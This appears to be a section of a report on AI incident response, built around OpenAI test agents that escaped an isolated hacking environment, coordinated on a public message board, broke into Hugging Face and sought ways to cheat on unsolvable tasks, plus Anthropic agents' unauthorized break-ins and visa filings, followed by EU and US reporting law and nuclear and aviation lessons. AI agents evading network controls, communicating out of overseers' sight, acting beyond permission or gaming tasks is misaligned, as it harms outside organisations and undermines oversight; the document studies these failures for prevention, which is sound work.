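These assumptions come from OpenAI's later description of its controls and from what its staff did. The company describes the controls as features of a test environment, not as claims in a published safety argument. It may have had an unpublished argument, since its employee Jasmine Wang helped lead a program on safety cases. But full safety cases for training were still an aspiration at OpenAI in September, so it probably had no complete safety case for these tests in July.

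A written argument would have shown how much depended on isolation. OpenAI could justify turning off safeguards because the agents supposedly couldn't affect anything outside the test. That justification no longer held once agents reached the internet in May, even if nobody expected them to attack another company. With a written argument in place, staff would have had to show again that the environment was isolated or turn the safeguards back on.

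Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. "Critical" is also the top level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published before the attack. OpenAI has since said that its Astra-class models may have abilities at that level.

### How much hindsight explains

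The attack on Hugging Face was hard to foresee. It surprised even one of the outside investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. On June 27, the on-call staff saw agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network, which was a much smaller problem.

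This kind of incident was also familiar. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that models had broken out of test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' intentions. After enough of these had ended harmlessly, another one could look routine, much as damaged O-rings did before the Challenger disaster.

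But noticing that agents were using the internet without permission was reason enough to pause the test, even for someone who didn't foresee an attack on Hugging Face. Pausing an internal test does little harm, so even a small chance of preventing a break-in would have justified it.

Responders identified the message board on June 27, yet eight days later the leaders handling the outage were still unaware of it. That makes it harder to blame those leaders individually for their decisions, but it is a serious fault in how OpenAI passed on information. One log entry, filed under the claim that agents cannot contact one another, could have connected the sightings in May, June and July.

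OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, though OpenAI also says that it used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behavior. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, so an alert from the current monitors would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

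### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had patched the server after July 5, but after July 20 it treated the isolation of its test environments as unproven. It shut down ExploitGym, and by July 25 had stopped all work with the research model behind most of the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also delayed the release of its Astra model. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards.

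The new security design assumes that agents may take over any single server or program, so it puts independent barriers around each one. The safety argument no longer depends on one shared server being secure, because the new design is supposed to hold even if a server fails.

OpenAI now requires its monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or tests. It is also writing rules on which behaviors staff must escalate. These include unauthorized contact between agents, so the sighting in late May would now qualify for escalation. OpenAI also plans to have the system end a test automatically if the staff on call do not respond to an alert within a short time.

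The investigation also identified unsolved tasks as a cause, one that had little to do with security. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for ways to cheat.

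Staff also have to be willing to speak up. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Wang and METR's main technical contact for the inquiry. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the reason for the dismissals, but if the fear is real, OpenAI may hear fewer warnings like the two emails either way.

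### What the outside inquiry left out

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company instead of the planned two and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

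Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the three investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators had no access to the model that ran 95 percent of the agents. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it, including one of the models involved in the attack. One investigator said their understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly once they received fuller data on their last visit.

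The inquiry's dates matter more for judging OpenAI's response to the warnings. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the sighting in late May. The June alert fell within those dates, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The inquiry also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR's report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show why staff let the test continue. The only account of that comes from OpenAI, which says its review is still going on.

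METR also admits to a conflict of interest. It needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Look-back reviews at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests, where it found break-ins at three organizations. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30.

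Anthropic could have searched its test records earlier. Booth recounts that in April, Anthropic disclosed that a model in internal use had gained unauthorized access. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. Anthropic's earliest break-in also dates from April, and a search that spring might have found it months sooner.

The July search had to be thorough because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Staff checking runs at random would have needed to review about 55,000 of them, or 39 percent, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six.

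Anthropic made further disclosures on September 9 and October 9. It reported, among other incidents, that its models had submitted visa forms once in May and 19 times in August before the company discovered the problem. The July search missed the May submission. That search covered cybersecurity tests, and submitting a visa form does not resemble a break-in. If staff had found the first form in July, they might have prevented the other 19.

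A look-back review should start from the claim that failed. If staff word it as "Our models do not break into other organizations during tests," they would search for hacking, while the broader "Our models do not act on outside systems without permission during tests" would also cover visa forms, purchases and emails. The review should include every kind of test or internal use that relies on the same claim. Before concluding that there are no other cases, staff should check that the search finds the ones they already know about, plus a few planted ones of a different kind.

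Anthropic also decided to cut live internet access in its internal evaluations. This addresses both the break-ins and the visa forms, though it will make some tests less realistic. Someone still has to check that the restriction works, since OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access either.

Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. Misuse is a different problem from models acting on their own, so the pause may have had little to do with the summer's incidents. But a failed claim about safeguards should lead to this kind of decision. If the filters are not good enough for the next model, the company should not rely on the old argument to release it.

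### Late disclosure by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection. It was much slower to disclose that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

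Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. (Whether the law required any of these reports is a separate question.)

Developers have a reason to delay warning another organization, because early findings are often wrong and a false alarm could damage a company's reputation. But the other organization often has evidence that the developer needs. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation, which helped confirm the connection within hours. A developer can give an early warning privately and mark it as provisional.

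Slow disclosure also delays other developers' investigations. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's public disclosure, eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, Anthropic might have found its April break-in about two months earlier.

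## Meet the legal duties to report and correct

OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Whether such a delay is lawful depends on the kind of AI, the harm and the country. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system is either AI for a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. General-purpose models power chatbots and agents, and the strictest rules apply to the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The provider is the company that puts the system or model on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses a system in its work.

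### The duties for a high-risk system

The provider first has to decide whether an event is a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the Act defines one as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms (quoted in draft guidance, European Commission, 2025). These are death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a doctor misses a tumor after trusting a faulty AI reading of a scan, the event can still count even though the doctor made the decision. A near miss is not a serious incident, even if it badly damages a claim in the safety argument.

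Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analyzing data on its performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider must use these data to check that the system still complies with the Act, and must also write a monitoring plan.

*Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities. The provider generally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is a breach of consumer or other individual rights that affects people in several countries. Within these limits, the provider has to report as soon as it finds that a causal link between its AI system and the incident is reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as it suspects one. It can send an incomplete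 report first and the rest later.

The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk from the incident and take corrective action. Before its investigators alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, the provider must inform the authorities, but it does not need their permission. A short first report is enough to let the engineers start work, though they should still save a copy of the old version.

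Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This duty depends on whether the system complies, so an incident alone does not trigger it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

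Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they have reason to think that normal use of the system creates a risk, they must stop using it.

Finally, Article 79 lets national authorities evaluate a system they have reason to think is dangerous. If the system breaks the rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, they can also demand measures for a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

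### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the later starting dates for high-risk systems apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The articles on monitoring, incident reports and authorities' powers keep their original date. The regulation also sets new dates for some rules unrelated to incidents, such as marking AI-generated content.

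| Duty or power | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale | 72 | August 2, 2026 |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents | 73 | August 2, 2026 |
| Authorities' power to order corrections | 79 | August 2, 2026 |
| Classification of systems as high-risk | 6 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Risk management throughout the system's life | 9 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
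| Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | 20 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Deployers' duties | 26 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

The 2027 date is for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and the 2028 date is for AI in regulated products. So Articles 72 and 73 already apply and Article 20 does not. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, also says that whatever the new regulation did not postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026.

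Articles 72 and 73 probably cover almost nothing yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2) supports this reading, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exceptions include systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A court could read these provisions differently, and a provider that already has a monitoring system loses little by using it.

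Article 111(2) could also affect how companies repair their systems. Suppose a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027. It can keep selling the same design for years without having to report serious incidents. If it redesigns the tool after a failure, it has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. A small patch might not count as a significant change, so the company has a legal reason to choose a patch even when the failure calls for a new design.

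The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but that guidance does not appear to be final. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on September 26 of that year and invited comments until November 7. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules starts.

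### One death and its deadlines

Suppose in early 2028 the invented chat company launches a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The system runs on the company's own model, which has systemic risk, and the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Because the company makes both the model and the system, it reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

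| Day | Event | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system ranks a call about chest pain as low priority, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives. | None yet, because nobody suspects the system. |
| 3 | The ambulance service replays the call and suspects the ranking. | It must immediately tell the company, then the authorities. The 10 days begin. |
| 4 | Engineers want to retrain the system to see whether the fault disappears. | They have to wait until the company has informed the AI Office. |
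| 5 | The company sends an incomplete report. | It has met the deadline, which was day 13. |
| 12 | The inquiry continues. | The AI Office must have taken appropriate measures by now, seven days after the report. |
| 20 | Staff find that the system misunderstands callers with certain regional accents. | The company has reason to think the system breaks the Act's accuracy rules, so it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it at once. |
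| 33 | The inquiry is still open. | An interim report is due under the Code, four weeks after the first. |
| 40 | The company finishes the repair and closes the inquiry. | A final report is due under the Code within 60 days, by day 100. |

The company had to report as soon as it suspected that the system had contributed to the death, so it should not treat day 13 as its target. The 10 days may begin before the company learns of the incident, because Article 73 counts them from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If the ambulance service had waited until day 8 to call, a cautious company would still have counted from day 3, leaving only five days to report. The company's contracts should therefore require customers to report a suspected death within a day.

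If the same death had happened in December 2026, the company would probably not have had to report it under Article 73, because the rule that makes such a system high-risk would not yet have applied. As the model's provider, the company would still have had to report the death.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

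The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report. These are 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for most other serious harms, the same as in Article 73. The Code adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. Signatories should also analyze the root cause, including any safeguard that failed, and look for related near misses in their monitoring data.

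The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports. Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both sets of rules to align their procedures where they can. The Commission has published a separate template for general-purpose models, and act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. The deadline under the Code was July 25, five days after its staff connected the agents to the attack. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required a report, and the answer matters for companies that don't want to submit one.

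The main argument against a duty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers who spoke about the case think this puts internal tests outside the Act's reach. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Act's definition of real-world testing slightly favors the developers, because it describes a trial that someone runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave.

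However, the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attackers as agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on "a powerful, unreleased model". That wording implies that customers could already use Sol. If so, the exemption is a poor defense for Sol's part in the attack, even if it protects OpenAI's work on the other model. The reason for exempting tests is also weaker when they affect others, and this one reached 41 of another company's servers.

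Severity is also disputed. The Act's list of harms does not mention hacking, so a break-in has to qualify as a harm it does list, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights like data protection. The Code mentions cyberattacks, but it is a voluntary way to show compliance and cannot add to the Act's definition.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. That seems the safest reading. The duty to report is clearest when a released model does serious damage to an identifiable victim, and it is doubtful when an unreleased model does something alarming but minor. These doubtful cases are often the early warnings most important to a safety argument.

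In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

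Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. It acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be, although its headline suggests that the company broke the rules. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, the company probably had no duty to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but a failed attempt may still not count as a serious incident. Either way, the AI Office first needed to know what had happened, and it could not rely on the reporting duty to find out.

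### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 9, 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported three days later that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin.

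Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the source for reports that the Commission was "investigating" the two companies. The Commission was investigating them in the ordinary sense of the word, but it had not opened formal proceedings, and Virkkunen spoke only of requests for information. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations as early as that month. Formal investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

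The Commission had asked both companies for more detail in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about risk assessment is the most useful for judging whether a company maintained its safety argument, because a company that had only patched a server would have little to write in reply. But the Commission still has to decide whether to believe the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it. They point out that the Act's most demanding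 duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They also want the AI Office to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### Reporting rules in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

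California's deadlines look similar to the EU's, but its definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to provoke it is excluded.

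The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to fit that last category. Some of the agents' behavior might qualify, since they bypassed OpenAI's network controls in a test of hacking, not of deception. But someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows that better information-sharing requirements are needed.

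Members of Congress have also pressured developers through letters, such as the one from Representative Casar's office about Anthropic's break-ins. These letters can get answers about a particular incident, but they don't create a legal duty to report future ones.

### No duty to rewrite the safety reasoning

None of these laws explicitly requires a company to rewrite its safety argument after an incident. In the emergency call example, the company could meet every deadline by retraining its system on the accents it misunderstood. It would not have to investigate why its tests had missed the problem, or whether the tests had also missed problems with children, people with speech disorders or callers whispering to hide from an intruder.

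Several duties come close to requiring providers to re-examine their safety arguments. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a risk assessment of that incident, but a provider could limit it to the failure that staff saw. Article 9 is broader. From December 2027 at the earliest, it will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously and use monitoring data to evaluate new ones. A provider could still comply by adding a line about accents to its list of risks, without examining the evidence for its claim about accuracy.

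For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not prescribe a structured argument. The Code comes closest to requiring one, because signatories must update their Model Report when their justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, and that justification is effectively a safety argument. But companies can choose not to sign the Code. California requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks every year and to give reasons for material changes. However, a framework describes how a company handles risk in general, so it can stay the same after an incident that disproves the safety argument for a particular model.

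A company can make up for this by linking the two processes itself. At the invented company, whoever sends a legal report could open an entry in the safety argument's log on the same day and list the claims that the incident might affect. The law allows the report to be incomplete at that stage, and the log entry can be incomplete too. The company would close the entry only after a reviewer had decided on each claim, even if the authorities had already closed their file. It could then also tell the AI Office, if asked, how the incident had changed its risk assessment.

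## Check the repair and pass on what was learned

An authority can close a case before anyone knows whether the repair worked. The company still has to test the repair, check whether the failure happens less often, correct the safety argument and warn others who rely on the same assumption.

### Find out whether the repair worked

Someone other than the engineers who built the repair should write the test cases, because those engineers will tend to test the variants they already had in mind. The tests should cover every version customers use, because some business customers may still be on an older version with the same fault.

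Tests show that a repair can stop the failure. To learn whether it does so in use, staff have to watch the rate that should fall. In the earlier example, harmful outputs rose from four a week to eight. Suppose engineers repair what they think is the cause. If staff judge the repair after one week and count five cases or fewer as success, they have a 19 percent chance of passing a useless repair and a 21 percent chance of failing a good one. Over four weeks, they would expect 32 cases if the repair did nothing and 16 if it worked. With a limit of 23 cases, the chances of error fall to about 6 and 4 percent. The company should therefore set the judging date four weeks after the repair and write down the limit in advance. (Checking every week would require a sequential test, as it does for a rising rate.)

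The count can also fall when the repair hasn't worked. Staff often start a repair after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway, so they should leave the bad week out of the comparison. Attackers may have moved to customers whose conversations the company can't read. The repair may also have made harmful answers harder for the monitors to recognize. Staff can check for this by planting known failures and seeing whether the monitors catch them.

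For very rare failures, waiting to see whether the failure recurs is no use. If a failure used to happen about once a year, the company would need three years without a case to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. The company has to rely on tests of the cause instead.

The invented company's log entry for the jailbreak from the forum post might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
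|---|---|
| Test of the repair | A second team wrote 60 new variants. All failed in the app, but some worked on an older version that two customers use. |
| Rate that should fall | Harmful answers, back to about four a week |
| Judging date | Four weeks after the second repair, with a limit of 23 cases in total |
| Amended claim | Claim 2 now allows 21 days from first use and six bypasses a year. |
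| Evidence still needed | Drills with methods the monitors have never seen |
| Remaining risk | About 3,400 harmful answers a year from bypasses. The chief executive accepts this for 90 days, provided that the assistant answers no questions about toxins. |
| People to tell | The supplier of the filter, and the two customers on the older version |

A named person has to accept the remaining risk, because otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else did.

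### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A company can easily neglect the last row of the table because its own product is already safer by then. In 1977 an American reactor builder learned something its other customers needed to know and did not tell them.

On September 24 of that year, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was running at no more than 9 percent of full power. According to testimony published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a false signal cut off the water to one of the plant's two steam generators. The reactor's cooling water heated up, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

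Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge there read high, making it look as if the reactor had too much water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they turned off the pumps. After about 20 minutes they realized that the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The fuel was undamaged, largely because the reactor had been producing so little heat.

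The plant's owner reported the stuck valve to the regulator, and an NRC record gives the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The more important discovery was that trained operators would turn off the emergency pumps during a leak, because every plant with a similar reactor relied on its operators to leave the pumps running. Someone who read only the recorded cause might have checked other plants for missing relays without learning what the operators had done.

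Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw this. Joe Kelly suggested in a memo on November 1, 1977, that the company warn its customers. As Devanney recounts in *A Little Background*, a colleague in the department responsible for training replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out OK. Bert Dunn, who led the company's analysis of emergency cooling, then wrote a stronger memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He called it mandatory to keep the pumps at full flow until they could make up for the heat the reactor was producing, and warned that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel.

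The training department worried that Dunn's instructions might damage the reactor's pipes, and in August 1978 it asked another department to settle the question. By March 1979 the company had still not sent the instructions to its customers. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had also pursued his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year before he met two of the agency's commissioners on March 22.

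Six days later, the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at 97 percent power. The same kind of relief valve opened and stuck. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

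The accident at Three Mile Island (TMI) began almost exactly as an earlier event at Davis-Besse had, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse. Dunn's company could have sent its customers a provisional warning while it studied the pipes. This criticism relies less on hindsight than in most such cases, because Dunn had described the danger in writing 13 months before the accident.

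### What the nuclear industry set up afterwards

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It analyzes events at each plant, sends the lessons to the others, and checks on later visits whether they have acted on them. Its ratings are confidential, but they affect what operators pay for insurance. The NRC set up its own office to study operating experience and began to estimate how close past events had come to damaging a reactor's core.

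These institutions addressed the failure to pass on warnings, but a plant's operators can receive a warning and still not act. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years. The NRC had asked plants at risk of such leaks to inspect their lids by the end of 2001, but then let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002.

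### Two ways aviation learns

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots. On December 1, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA started a program for reporting such near misses the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes names before sharing reports and sends alerts about hazards that need attention.

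The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Like complaints, these reports are more useful for identifying a hazard, such as the ambiguous approach to Dulles, than for measuring how often it occurs.

In the second method, the NTSB investigates an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The board then publishes whether the response is acceptable, so the public can see when an official ignores a recommendation. It keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the board gives up.

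The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and recipients have acted acceptably on about 80 percent of them. In 1974 the board reported a figure of half, but that counted only recommendations that became mandatory orders. The newer figure also includes acceptable alternatives, and it does not measure how quickly recipients acted. For example, the board began calling for automatic controls to prevent train collisions after a crash in 1969, and American railroads finished installing them in 2020.

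### Why AI developers share less

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous in an incident report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. But because there are so few, a developer can warn all the others with a few phone calls.

Developers also compete, and a useful report may reveal how a company trains its models or what it plans to release. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much the developers use the agreement, and it doesn't clearly cover failed safety arguments, such as one that relied on release tests that never measured sycophancy.

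Models are also replaced quickly, so a recommendation about one version may be useless by the time everyone has agreed on it. The lesson should therefore describe the claim that failed. For example, the lesson that monitors checking one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many will still be useful after the current models are replaced.

Publishing a description of a jailbreak can help people use it, a danger that did not arise in publishing the ambiguous approach to Dulles. The invented company could therefore send the full method privately to its filter supplier, and tell other developers only which kind of test missed the jailbreak and how to check their own systems.

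Ordinary business disclosure does not fill this gap. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 publicly reported AI incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched a year of each company's main securities filings. The filings specifically mentioned only four of the incidents, or 1.3 percent. Three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about AI risks, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 of them.

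The few incidents that companies did disclose had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. General Motors, for example, reported an impact of about $478 million from its driverless car business, Cruise. The study shows that a developer looking for lessons from others would find almost none in these filings. It does not show that any company broke the law, because securities rules require companies to disclose only what matters to investors. It also excludes private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

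### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) proposes changes to the reporting laws in American states and the EU. California officials had said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. EU rules do not require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons between developers.

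GovAI wants the law to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner. Governments would try out safe harbors, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan their repairs, and someone would check that they had made the repairs and shared the lessons.

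The last proposal resembles the NTSB's tracked recommendations. The one on near misses is more controversial. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading developers, had argued in May that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other warning signs. Pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary, which supports this view, and a broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But aviation also requires operators to report certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Lawmakers could likewise require reports of a few kinds of AI near miss, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and leave the rest voluntary. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favor combining mandatory and voluntary reporting.

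The case for safe harbors is that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The objection is that a large company could use a report to escape responsibility for harm it should have prevented. Aviation's safe harbor is narrow, since it protects people who made honest mistakes and does not apply to accidents. A safe harbor for AI should at least leave victims free to sue.

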